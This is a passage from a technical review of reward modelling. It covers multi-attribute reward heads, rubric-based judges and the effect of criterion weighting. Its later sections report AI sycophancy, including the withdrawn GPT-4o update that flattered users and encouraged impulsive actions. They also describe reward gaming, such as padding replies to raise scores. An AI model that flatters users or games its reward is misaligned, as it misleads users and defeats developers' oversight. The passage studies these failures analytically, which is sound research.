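Suppose half of the versions predict a 90% chance that reply A is more honest, and half predict a 10% chance. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A label would therefore provide about 0.53 bits of information about which versions are right. If every version predicted 50%, a label would provide no information about which versions are right, because either label would fit all of them equally well.

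Choosing labels this way improved concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random. Laguna and colleagues show the reduction in labels needed only as learning curves, averaged over five runs, and give no percentage. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every selection method. A model can therefore predict overall preferences just as well even when it is less accurate on the concepts that are supposed to explain them.

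The problem in this experiment was also easier than it would be with human ratings. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. The ten concepts were therefore certain to be enough to explain the overall preferences, which might not be true of human ratings.

When the researchers switched from Llama-2-7B to the newer Llama-3-8B, extra concept labels hardly helped, because Llama-3-8B's representation already tracked the concepts closely. They suspect that the model had seen the UltraFeedback dataset in pretraining. A stronger language model might also represent these concepts better even without having seen the dataset.

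Even with a bottleneck, a concept score can contain information other than what its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Because CB-RM also trains the concept scores to predict the overall choice, the readability score could include information about correctness if that improved the prediction.

### Training overall and attribute heads together

Attribute ratings are scarce, while overall comparisons are plentiful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore train an overall head and several attribute heads on one shared network. Their method, SMORM, adds the two losses:

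L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + Σ_k (r_k − rating_k)²

The two terms can use different prompts and replies. The main theorem assumes that the attributes, taken together, do not correlate negatively with the overall score. An individual attribute still may. With K attributes, the theorem then gives a lower bound on the average attribute score:

(r₁ + … + r_K) / K ≥ c × r − ε

Here c and ε are nonnegative constants. A high overall score is supposed to guarantee a fairly high average, but the average gives little information about the separate considerations. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 average 4, so a reply could meet a lower bound of 4 on the average while scoring 0 for correctness. The theorem also assumes that the representation is bounded, and for any bounded representation the inequality holds if ε is large enough, so it is informative only when ε is small.

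According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head when there is enough data, and the experimental results are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with the attribute heads' scores averaged into one.

| Base model and data | Overall head, alone | Overall head, joint | Attribute heads, alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
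| Gemma-2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 comparisons and *HelpSteer2* | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 comparisons and *HelpSteer2* | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The joint models had more training data than either kind of model trained alone. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained joint models on comparisons derived from the attribute ratings, which added no new human judgments. The attribute heads still improved, from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Both started near chance, so the gains may show only that the second loss made a poorly trained model easier to train.

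The tests measure whether the average of the attribute heads picks the better reply overall. This average would also improve if joint training had made the heads less distinct, with each one scoring something closer to general quality. To rule that out, researchers would need to test each head on its own attribute, using replies that are similar on the other attributes.

### Does shared training separate the considerations?

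Training on separate ratings encourages separate scores only where the ratings differ. In *HelpSteer2*, a correctness head that copied the helpfulness rating would miss only 11% of the variation in correctness, and some of that 11% is disagreement between raters. Learning the difference would therefore reduce the training error only slightly. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness, so a verbosity head that copied the helpfulness rating would make large errors.

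Wang and colleagues argue that a verbosity head helps the *HelpSteer2* models distinguish length from quality. This is plausible, but even if a network predicted both verbosity and helpfulness ratings well, length could still affect its helpfulness score wherever length and helpfulness were correlated in the training data.

Training a shared network on several goals can also cause interference between them. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models were less accurate than their specialist models, but the mixed models had one head for both goals, so the result does not show how separate heads would perform. ArmoRM's heads cannot interfere with one another in training, because the network is frozen and each head is fitted by its own regression. However, the heads can use only the information that training on overall preferences left in the network's representation.

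*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares reward-model designs more directly, using them to train an assistant that handles images and text. On a test of risks that arise from combining the two, a design with parallel heads raised the assistant's safety score from 38.78% to 63.47%. A sequential design, which first predicted the attributes and then calculated an overall score from them, helped only marginally. With a single head, the assistant became much worse than before training. The paper attributes this to the single-head model's failure to learn a useful reward, so the comparison may reflect a failed training run more than the benefits of separation.

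Even with separate heads, developers may not be able to adjust one consideration alone. ArmoRM's honesty and safety scores are strongly correlated, so increasing the weight on honesty would usually also raise the overall scores of replies with high safety scores.

### Does an "honesty" head measure honesty?

Each head is named after the question asked when its labels were collected. ArmoRM's honesty head learned to predict GPT-4's ratings, including any mistakes that depend on tone or length. Those ratings cover only UltraFeedback, so the honesty head has no training examples from the dataset used to train the safety head. The gate still uses both heads on every prompt.

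To validate a scale, psychologists check that it agrees with other measures of the same quality and agrees less with measures of different qualities. ArmoRM allows this test because it has one helpfulness head trained on human ratings and another trained on GPT-4's. If the heads' names are accurate, the two helpfulness heads should agree with each other more than the GPT-4 helpfulness head agrees with the GPT-4 honesty head. The reverse would suggest that the heads mainly reflect who did the rating. The ArmoRM paper does not report these correlations.

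Nadaf compared better and worse replies to find a direction in each model's internal representations for each of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Similarities ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork, which has one head, and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. ArmoRM therefore had both the least similar pair and the most similar pair. These directions came from pairs of replies and are not the weights of ArmoRM's heads, which Nadaf's software can also compare.

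Correlations alone can't show whether a reward model separates honesty from safety, because honest replies may really be safer on average. A better test changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the reply alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tries to do this by having a language model rewrite replies, but the rewriter also changes other things, such as correcting typos.

Suppose a cheerful reply with typos scores 5, cheerfulness is worth 2 points and correcting the typos is worth 1. A gloomy rewrite that also corrects the typos scores 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, so cheerfulness seems to be worth only 1 point. Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the gloomy version to be cheerful again. The second rewrite, also without typos, scores 6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of 2.

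The correction matters in practice, because ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution when the researchers reversed the sentiment of HH-RLHF replies and then reversed it back. The method works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the attribute's effect on the score. If the rewriter made replies longer only when making them cheerful, for example, the estimate would still be wrong.

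Applying this method to each head separately would directly test whether the heads measure the attributes they are named for. If they do, making a reply more honest should raise the honesty score and leave the readability score nearly unchanged. But some attributes are hard to change alone. For example, correcting a false answer usually makes it more helpful too. The rewriter also needs a definition of honesty, which may differ from the one the raters used.

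Separate training can at least lead to recognisably different behaviour. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes an assistant with one output head for helpfulness and another for honesty. When asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head added speculation about the player's future, while the honesty head kept to the source passage. When asked for a script to find credit card numbers in files, the honesty head avoided a factual mistake that the helpfulness head made, so its answer was arguably also more helpful. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the heads differ this way.

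### Should values have separate scales at all?

Some critics object to training on separate ratings at all, because scores of 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm don't show which matters more, and any rule for adding them may fail in cases its designers did not foresee. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that have no common unit of measurement from options that cannot be compared. There may be no rate at which kindness converts into accuracy, yet telling a patient the correct dose is clearly better than giving a soothing wrong answer. The critics therefore argue that developers should ask people which reply is better with respect to some broad aim, such as benefiting humanity, and train on those judgments.

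A reward model trained on overall ratings gives each reply a single score. If it scores a more helpful reply and a safer one equally, those scores reflect a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, whether or not anyone can see it. Separate scores make the trade-off easier to inspect and dispute. Evidence from *Safe RLHF* also suggests that people are less consistent when they must weigh helpfulness against safety in one overall judgment.

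The objection is stronger against fixed weights, because a point of safety may matter a great deal in a question about explosives and hardly at all in one about soup. ArmoRM and CB-RM change the weights with the prompt, but within a prompt, enough helpfulness can still make up for any lack of safety. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be safe, which would have ruled out such trade-offs. That constraint was difficult to train with, so they limited the average across replies instead.

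Developers can also collect both ratings and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people rated each reply's attributes and then chose between the replies. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may reflect the coarse five-point scale or the other attributes, but the comparisons added information. A reward model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for the ratings alone and 92.7 for the comparisons alone.

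## Do rubrics recover what an overall rating leaves out?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a reply. Unlike with a set of attribute heads, the criteria can change with each prompt, and the judge is usually a general language model that reads them as text. Anyone can therefore read the criteria the score is supposed to depend on, and change them without retraining the judge.

### How rubric scoring works

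Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight.
2. A judge model reads the prompt, one reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it.
3. The judge does the same for every other criterion.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one score.

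Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a paper from Meta, write the formula as

score = Σ w_k g_k

Here g_k is 1 if the reply meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. No weight needs to be negative, because we can reword a fault such as "invents sources" as the merit "does not invent sources".

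Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, and the judge compares two replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these weights, A scores 6 and B scores 4. With equal weights, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so the ranking reverses. The rubric shows how the replies differ, but someone still has to decide how much each difference matters.

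The result also depends on how many criteria the rubric divides each quality into. If the rubric had four more criteria about presentation, each with a weight of 1, and only B met them, B would win by 8 to 6.

The idea is older than the current methods. In 2022, DeepMind gave its chat assistant Sparrow 23 rules, such as not making threats. People tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and judged whether it had. DeepMind then trained a model on their judgments to predict violations. In 2024, OpenAI described rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks a reply for features such as an apology or a judgmental tone. A weighted sum of the results adjusts the score from an ordinary reward model. Both systems used lists written in advance, mostly about safety, while newer rubrics often have criteria written for a single prompt.

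### How much does an overall comparison reveal about one criterion?

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that an overall comparison carries much less information about a criterion than a comparison on that criterion alone. Let Δ_m be the difference between two replies on criterion m. A judge who considers only that criterion prefers the first reply with probability

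p_crit = σ(βΔ_m)

where β measures how sensitive the judge is to differences. An overall judge gives criterion m a weight of α_m and also responds to everything else, which contributes Z_m:

p_hol = σ(β(α_m Δ_m + Z_m))

Fisher information measures how precisely a judgment can pin down an unknown quantity. If each of n independent judgments carries information I, the typical error in the estimate is about 1/√(nI). The ratio of the information about Δ_m in the two kinds of comparison is

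I_hol / I_crit = α_m² × p_hol(1 − p_hol) / (p_crit(1 − p_crit))

When both comparisons are close to 50%, the ratio is α_m². With 13 equally weighted criteria, the number in the researchers' rubric for stories, an overall comparison carries 1/169 as much information about each criterion as a separate question about that criterion. But asking about all 13 criteria takes 13 judgments, so for the same total number of judgments, separate questions would provide 13 times as much information about each criterion.

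The argument assumes that both judges have the same β, that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the other differences are fixed. The result depends largely on the first two assumptions, which together make the overall judge respond to an average of the differences. Adding criteria therefore reduces the influence of each one without making the judge more decisive.

If raters instead add up the differences, so that their score is the helpfulness rating plus twice the safety rating, the weights add up to 3. With the same β and a close pair, an overall comparison would then carry as much information about helpfulness as a direct question about helpfulness, and four times as much about safety as a direct question about safety. This assumes that the developer already knows how the pair differs on the other rating.

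The ratio can also exceed 1 when a criterion is very one-sided. Suppose a judge asked only about that criterion would choose the first reply 99% of the time, while the overall comparison is even. With α_m = 1/3, the overall comparison gives nearly three times as much information about the size of the difference on that criterion as the direct question does, because the direct question almost always gets the same answer.

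Motwani and colleagues call their analysis informal. Its conclusion about attribution is more robust than the 1/K² figure for K equally weighted criteria, because the developer doesn't know Z_m. The developer cannot tell from an overall verdict whether the target criterion or something else decided it, however sensitive the judge is.

Their experiments give only partial support. They trained a small language model to write stories, introducing the criteria one at a time. It won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model on one benchmark, while a version trained on pairwise comparisons without this schedule won 69.6%. On a second benchmark, the first version scored 80.9 and the pairwise version scored 82.0. The two versions differed in both the schedule and the method of judging, so the results don't isolate the effect of asking about one criterion at a time.

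### Do more precise criteria help the same judge?

Shen and colleagues tested rubrics while keeping the judge model fixed. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, first gives a language model the prompt and eight sample replies and asks it for criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. A filter then removes redundant criteria and any that favour a weak model's reply over a stronger model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

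The last step reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are positively correlated. The weights are Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the verdicts and 1 is a column of ones. If three criteria have equal variances, two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both, then each of the first two gets a weight of about 0.73 and the third gets 1. Splitting one quality into two similar criteria therefore no longer doubles its influence.

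The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge ordered correctly. JudgeBench contains pairs of replies to difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The researchers used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both replies. PPE contains about 10,200 human choices from LMArena.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
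|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample replies | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Recursive, model's weights | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Recursive, correlation-adjusted | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges did worse with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric, so writing criteria is not enough. The full method improved both judges. Its largest gain was 17.7 points, for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, but its gains on human choices were smaller, at 6.6 and 4.0 points.

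Some of the JudgeBench gain may come from the sample replies, because half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. If a sample contained the right answer to a mathematics problem, a criterion could include that answer, and the judge would then be checking replies against it. This can't be the whole explanation, because rubrics written with the same kinds of samples didn't help Llama until the recursive steps refined them.

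### Decomposition or a larger judge?

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, a paper from Alibaba, report a higher score than the best trained reward model in their comparison. Their system, OpenRS, follows a written guide to making rubrics. For each pair of replies, the judge model lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria based on them, and compares the replies on each criterion with a score v_k from −2 to 2. The result is a weighted average:

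s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

OpenRS runs each comparison in both orders and accepts a preference only if the two results agree. With a 235-billion-parameter judge, it scored 90.7 on *RewardBench 2*, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1. The next table adds a comparison in which both systems use the same underlying model, Qwen3-8B.

| System | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
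|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-30B | 83.7 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 86.4 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |

At the same size, OpenRS does worse on *RewardBench 2* but much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so its average is higher (82.6 against 77.6). It also does worse on PPE, the only test here built from ordinary users' choices. The 8B judge's main weakness on *RewardBench 2* is checking whether responses follow precise instructions, where it scores 26.9%.

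Moving from the 8B judge to the 235B judge adds 15.6 points on *RewardBench 2*. When Jia and colleagues tested the 235B judge with their original, unrefined guide, it scored 85.4, only 1.3 points above the Skywork model, so most of the 6.6-point lead depends on the refinement. They refined the guide through an automated search for wording that produced judgments matching about 2,000 human-labelled comparisons. OpenRS therefore learns from overall preferences too, though it stores the result as text.

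Looking for differences first also helped; without that step, the score fell to 88.9. But the published tests don't include the same 235B model giving only an overall verdict, so we can't tell how much decomposition itself contributes.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) does include that baseline. It tests how well a judge's verdicts match human choices between computer programs, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge throughout. A plain overall verdict matched people's choices 60.4% of the time. Recursive Rubric Decomposition matched them only 51.6% of the time with correlation-adjusted weights and 55.0% with the model's own weights. In Meta's tests, the correlation-adjusted weights did better than the model's own.

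Much of the problem was that the judge had scored each program separately. Two programs might both meet the criterion "has a clear layout", for example, even though one is obviously clearer. When the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%.

The full *CriterAlign* system reached 66.3% accuracy, but it also included written guidance about what people tend to value. A language model wrote this guidance after looking for patterns in the judge's disagreements with people on separate training examples. On this task, the guidance helped more than dividing the judgment into criteria. Adding only the guidance to the plain judge raised its accuracy to 64.4%, while decomposition without the guidance reached 62.2%.

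### When separate questions do worse

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found no general advantage for decomposed rubrics. The study compared ratings from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with human ratings of student essays and of how well replies followed instructions. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

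For instruction following, three experts had rated 250 replies from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instructions. GPT-4o's overall ratings agreed with the experts' at 0.536. Its answers to the separate questions agreed with the experts' at 0.167 when it answered them all in a single call, and at 0.464 when each question had its own call, which is much closer to the agreement on overall ratings but still lower. Llama showed the same pattern, with 0.470 for overall ratings, 0.166 for questions in a single call and 0.445 for questions in separate calls.

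When the models answered all the questions in a single call, their answers leaned heavily toward "yes". This resembles the halo effect in human ratings, and it means that a model may not judge each question separately even when it gives each one its own answer. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better with many questions at once.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that aggregation also explains the lower agreement, but it can't easily explain the gap between 0.536 and 0.464. They scored each reply by the share of "yes" answers, which counts a trivial instruction as much as a crucial one. If a prompt asks for a vegan recipe in a friendly tone, a friendly recipe with chicken and a curt vegan one both score 50%. However, the 0.464 figure compares one set of separate answers with another, and the equal weights apply to both sets.

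Their explanation fits another of their results better. The experts' overall ratings agreed with their own shares of "yes" answers at only about 0.53, so an unweighted checklist did not reproduce the overall rating even when people filled it in. The same people had judged the same replies, so the disagreement can't come from a poor judge model. Some of it probably comes from noise and coarse scales, and some may come from unequal weights or from considerations missing from the questions.

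The essay results were mixed. For one writing task with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people more on four of five separate qualities than on the overall grade. For the other two tasks, it usually agreed more on the overall grade. Adding examples and context to the separate questions raised agreement, but agreement was higher than on the overall grade for only three of the eight qualities.

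To compare separate essay scores with overall grades, the researchers used Pareto dominance, which ranks one essay above another only if the first scores at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one. This method doesn't require choosing weights for the qualities, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank an essay with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 above one with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3, though most teachers would probably prefer the first.

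### Equal weights can have unequal effects

Even explicit weights may not be the weights a rubric actually applies. Many systems use the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no, often by subtracting the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, write the judge's score on criterion k as

D_k = a_k + Δ_k Y_k + ε_k

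Y_k is 1 if the reply actually meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The constant a_k is the average score of replies that don't meet the criterion, and the gain Δ_k is how much higher the average score is for replies that do. The remaining error is ε_k. Meeting a criterion with a stated weight of w_k therefore adds w_k Δ_k to the total on average.

Suppose three criteria have equal weights and gains of 12, 3 and 3. A reply that meets only the first gets 12 points from the gains, while a reply that meets the other two gets 6. The first reply scores higher although it meets fewer criteria, perhaps only because the judge is more confident about word counts than about tone.

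The researchers measured the gains with Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset that Xie and colleagues built. The gains averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem, because their gain depends on how often the judge is right. That gain averaged 0.71 and also varied between criteria.

When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of groups of replies in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. A small gain often means that the judge's scores barely distinguish replies that meet the criterion from those that don't, and dividing by that gain magnifies the errors. They got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two replies.

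"Right order" here means that replies meeting more criteria rank higher, so the experiment measures agreement with the rubric, not with people's preferences. For developers, the result bears more on whether the score reflects the stated weights than on whether each criterion can be adjusted separately. Doubling a criterion's stated weight still doubles its contribution, but giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness doesn't guarantee that safety counts for twice as much.

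### Predicting a choice without recovering the reasons

A rubric can predict which reply people will choose and still give the wrong reasons for their choice. For example, people often choose longer replies, so a judge could favour the longer one and then write a plausible criterion about thoroughness.

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to list the differences between two replies, turn the important ones into criteria, judge the replies on each criterion and choose a winner. They tested the model on comparisons from HelpSteer3, a successor to *HelpSteer2*, and measured how many of the reference reasons its explanations included.

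| Training | Correct choices | Reference reasons found | Correct without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for correct choices | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for correct choices with matching reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding the model only for correct choices improved its accuracy slightly, but its explanations included far fewer of the reference reasons, a drop that accuracy alone would not show.

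Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, reconstructed the reference reasons from comparisons on which the annotators agreed, so they are not the raters' own statements. The reasons used in training came from a related Qwen model, so part of the improvement in the last row may reflect a shared style of explanation. The experiment shows that accuracy and stated reasons don't always improve together, but not that the final system recovered why people chose as they did.

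Other rubric methods also use models to determine what counts as a reason. The filter in Recursive Rubric Decomposition is based on the assumption that a good criterion favours GPT-4o's replies over those of Llama-3-8B. If people preferred the weaker model's replies because they were shorter, the filter would tend to remove brevity from the rubric. Existing preference data can also suggest reasons, but these are only inferences unless raters confirm them.

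The verdicts on individual criteria are more reliable than the choice of criteria, at least when the criteria are concrete. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and, after weighting, agreed with 90.9%. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, which are also harder to assess with a simple automatic check.

They also found that a small judge's representation can contain information that its generated answers don't reflect. On science questions, Qwen3-1.7B's generated answers scored 0.443 on macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" verdicts equally. A linear probe on the same model, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, scored 0.835. This shows that a small model can imitate a larger judge with little compute, but it doesn't show whether people would give the same verdicts.

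### How laboratories use rubrics in training

In Alibaba's 2026 paper, Jia and colleagues describe using OpenRS to train an in-house language model with 235 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generates a group of replies, and the judge compares each reply with one chosen at random from the group. The reward is

R = s + γ Σ φ_c

where s is the result of that comparison. Each φ_c is +1 if the reply satisfies a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit, and −1 if it doesn't. The constant γ sets the importance of these constraints, so a strict requirement still trades off against quality unless γ is large.

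The team kept the model and training data the same and changed only the source of the reward. The average score across five benchmarks was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 when the rubric judge scored replies one at a time, and 71.3 when it compared them. Most of the gain came from a test of how well a model judges creative writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on a test of emotional intelligence fell by one point. The judge needed 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of the training time, more than generating the replies.

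In Meta's experiments, Shen and colleagues trained two smaller public models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on real users' requests, with recursively refined rubrics as the reward. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Both models also improved on two outside benchmarks, including a difficult set of health questions. The benchmark results are more informative than the rise in reward, which may show only that a model has learned to get higher scores from its judge.

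Motwani and colleagues at Oxford and Microsoft Research used the untrained version of the model as the judge. They added a new criterion every 100 steps, gave it half the total weight, and divided the other half equally among the earlier criteria. By the end, originality had a weight of 1/2 and each of the other 12 criteria, including whether the story followed the prompt, had 1/24. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

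These weights served to focus training on one skill at a time and were not estimates of what readers value. On one benchmark, three random orders of the criteria matched or beat the planned order, but two of them did worse on another.

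## What goes wrong when considerations stay mixed, and can it be repaired?

A reward model can rank ordinary replies well while crediting the wrong consideration. This mistake matters more once developers use the score to select replies or train an assistant, because training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily.

### How optimisation magnifies a mistake

Suppose raters care only about quality, but in every comparison the better reply is also longer. Each reply has the same rating for quality and length: 1 and 1, 2 and 2, or 3 and 3. A reward model with weights of 1 on quality and 0 on length gives these replies the same scores as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so both fit the data perfectly. Their scores differ only when the assistant produces replies whose quality and length ratings differ.

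| Reply | Quality | Length | Score, weights 1 and 0 | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Better researched | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

The second reward model scores the padded reply highest, even though that reply has the lowest quality. Padding a reply is also easier than researching it, so an assistant in training will probably discover padding first as a way to raise its score.

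Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far such a shift can go. If training maximises the score minus the usual penalty λ·D for moving away from the starting point, the best possible result multiplies the original chance of each reply by e^(r/λ) and rescales the chances to add up to 1. Let p be how often the assistant agrees with users who are wrong. When the penalty is strong, p changes by approximately

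p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies) / λ

Suppose p is 30%, every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correcting one, and λ is 1. The exact calculation then shows agreement rising to 41%, or to 76% if λ is 0.25. If the assistant almost never agreed with false claims initially, p(1 − p) would be close to zero and there would be little agreement to magnify.

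Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose all correcting replies score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Correcting replies score higher on average, and training with λ at 2 reduces the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 26%. Lowering λ to 0.5 strengthens the optimisation and raises that share to 71%, because training concentrates on the rare agreeing replies that score 3. Similarly, best-of-n sampling selects an agreeing reply 12% of the time when n is 4, but 86% of the time when n is 64. A reward model could therefore appear to reduce sycophancy in a test with mild optimisation, yet increase it under stronger optimisation.

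### Misplaced credit or a real preference?

In the padding example, the raters wanted quality, but the reward model partly rewarded length. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. If a person always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one, colour predicts every choice as well as size does. The reward model may then favour a small red box over a large blue one, although the person cared about size. When people also gave their reasons, and training tied the score to those reasons, reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate after the colours changed.

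Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain that an irrelevant feature can gain weight either because it predicts the winner itself or because it correlates with a relevant feature that does. Both depend on which replies are in the data, not how many there are.

But sometimes raters choose the flattering reply because it flatters them. A reward model that learns this has copied their preference correctly. Separate scores for flattery and accuracy would make the preference visible, but the assistant would flatter people just as much if the developer combined the scores using the raters' own weights. To reduce the flattery, someone has to choose different weights.

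One way to tell the two cases apart is to show raters two replies that differ only in the suspect feature. If the raters have no preference but the reward model scores the replies differently, the fault is in the model.

### Sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

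OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more cautious. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and newer data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

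This makes the thumbs ratings a likely contributor, but not the proven cause. Neither account reports results for a model trained with every change except the new reward, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

The case also shows that separate signals are not enough to prevent sycophancy, because OpenAI was already combining several rewards with chosen weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, while user feedback favours the flattering reply by 2. If user feedback has a share w of the total weight, the honest reply leads by

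(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

The flattering reply wins as soon as w exceeds one third, even though both signals are separate and neither has changed.

Users seemed to like the updated model in a small trial before its release, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users.

Controlled experiments also suggest that people prefer sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned a version that endorsed their actions or one that did not. Those who got the endorsing version rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.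 They also became more convinced that they had been right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The results were similar when another 804 people read replies about imaginary conflicts. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over honest advice. However, users who give a flattering reply a thumbs-up in a chat app are also judging that reply on its own.

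Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may believe a false claim in the prompt. They did not test this, but they did measure how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made an assistant more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

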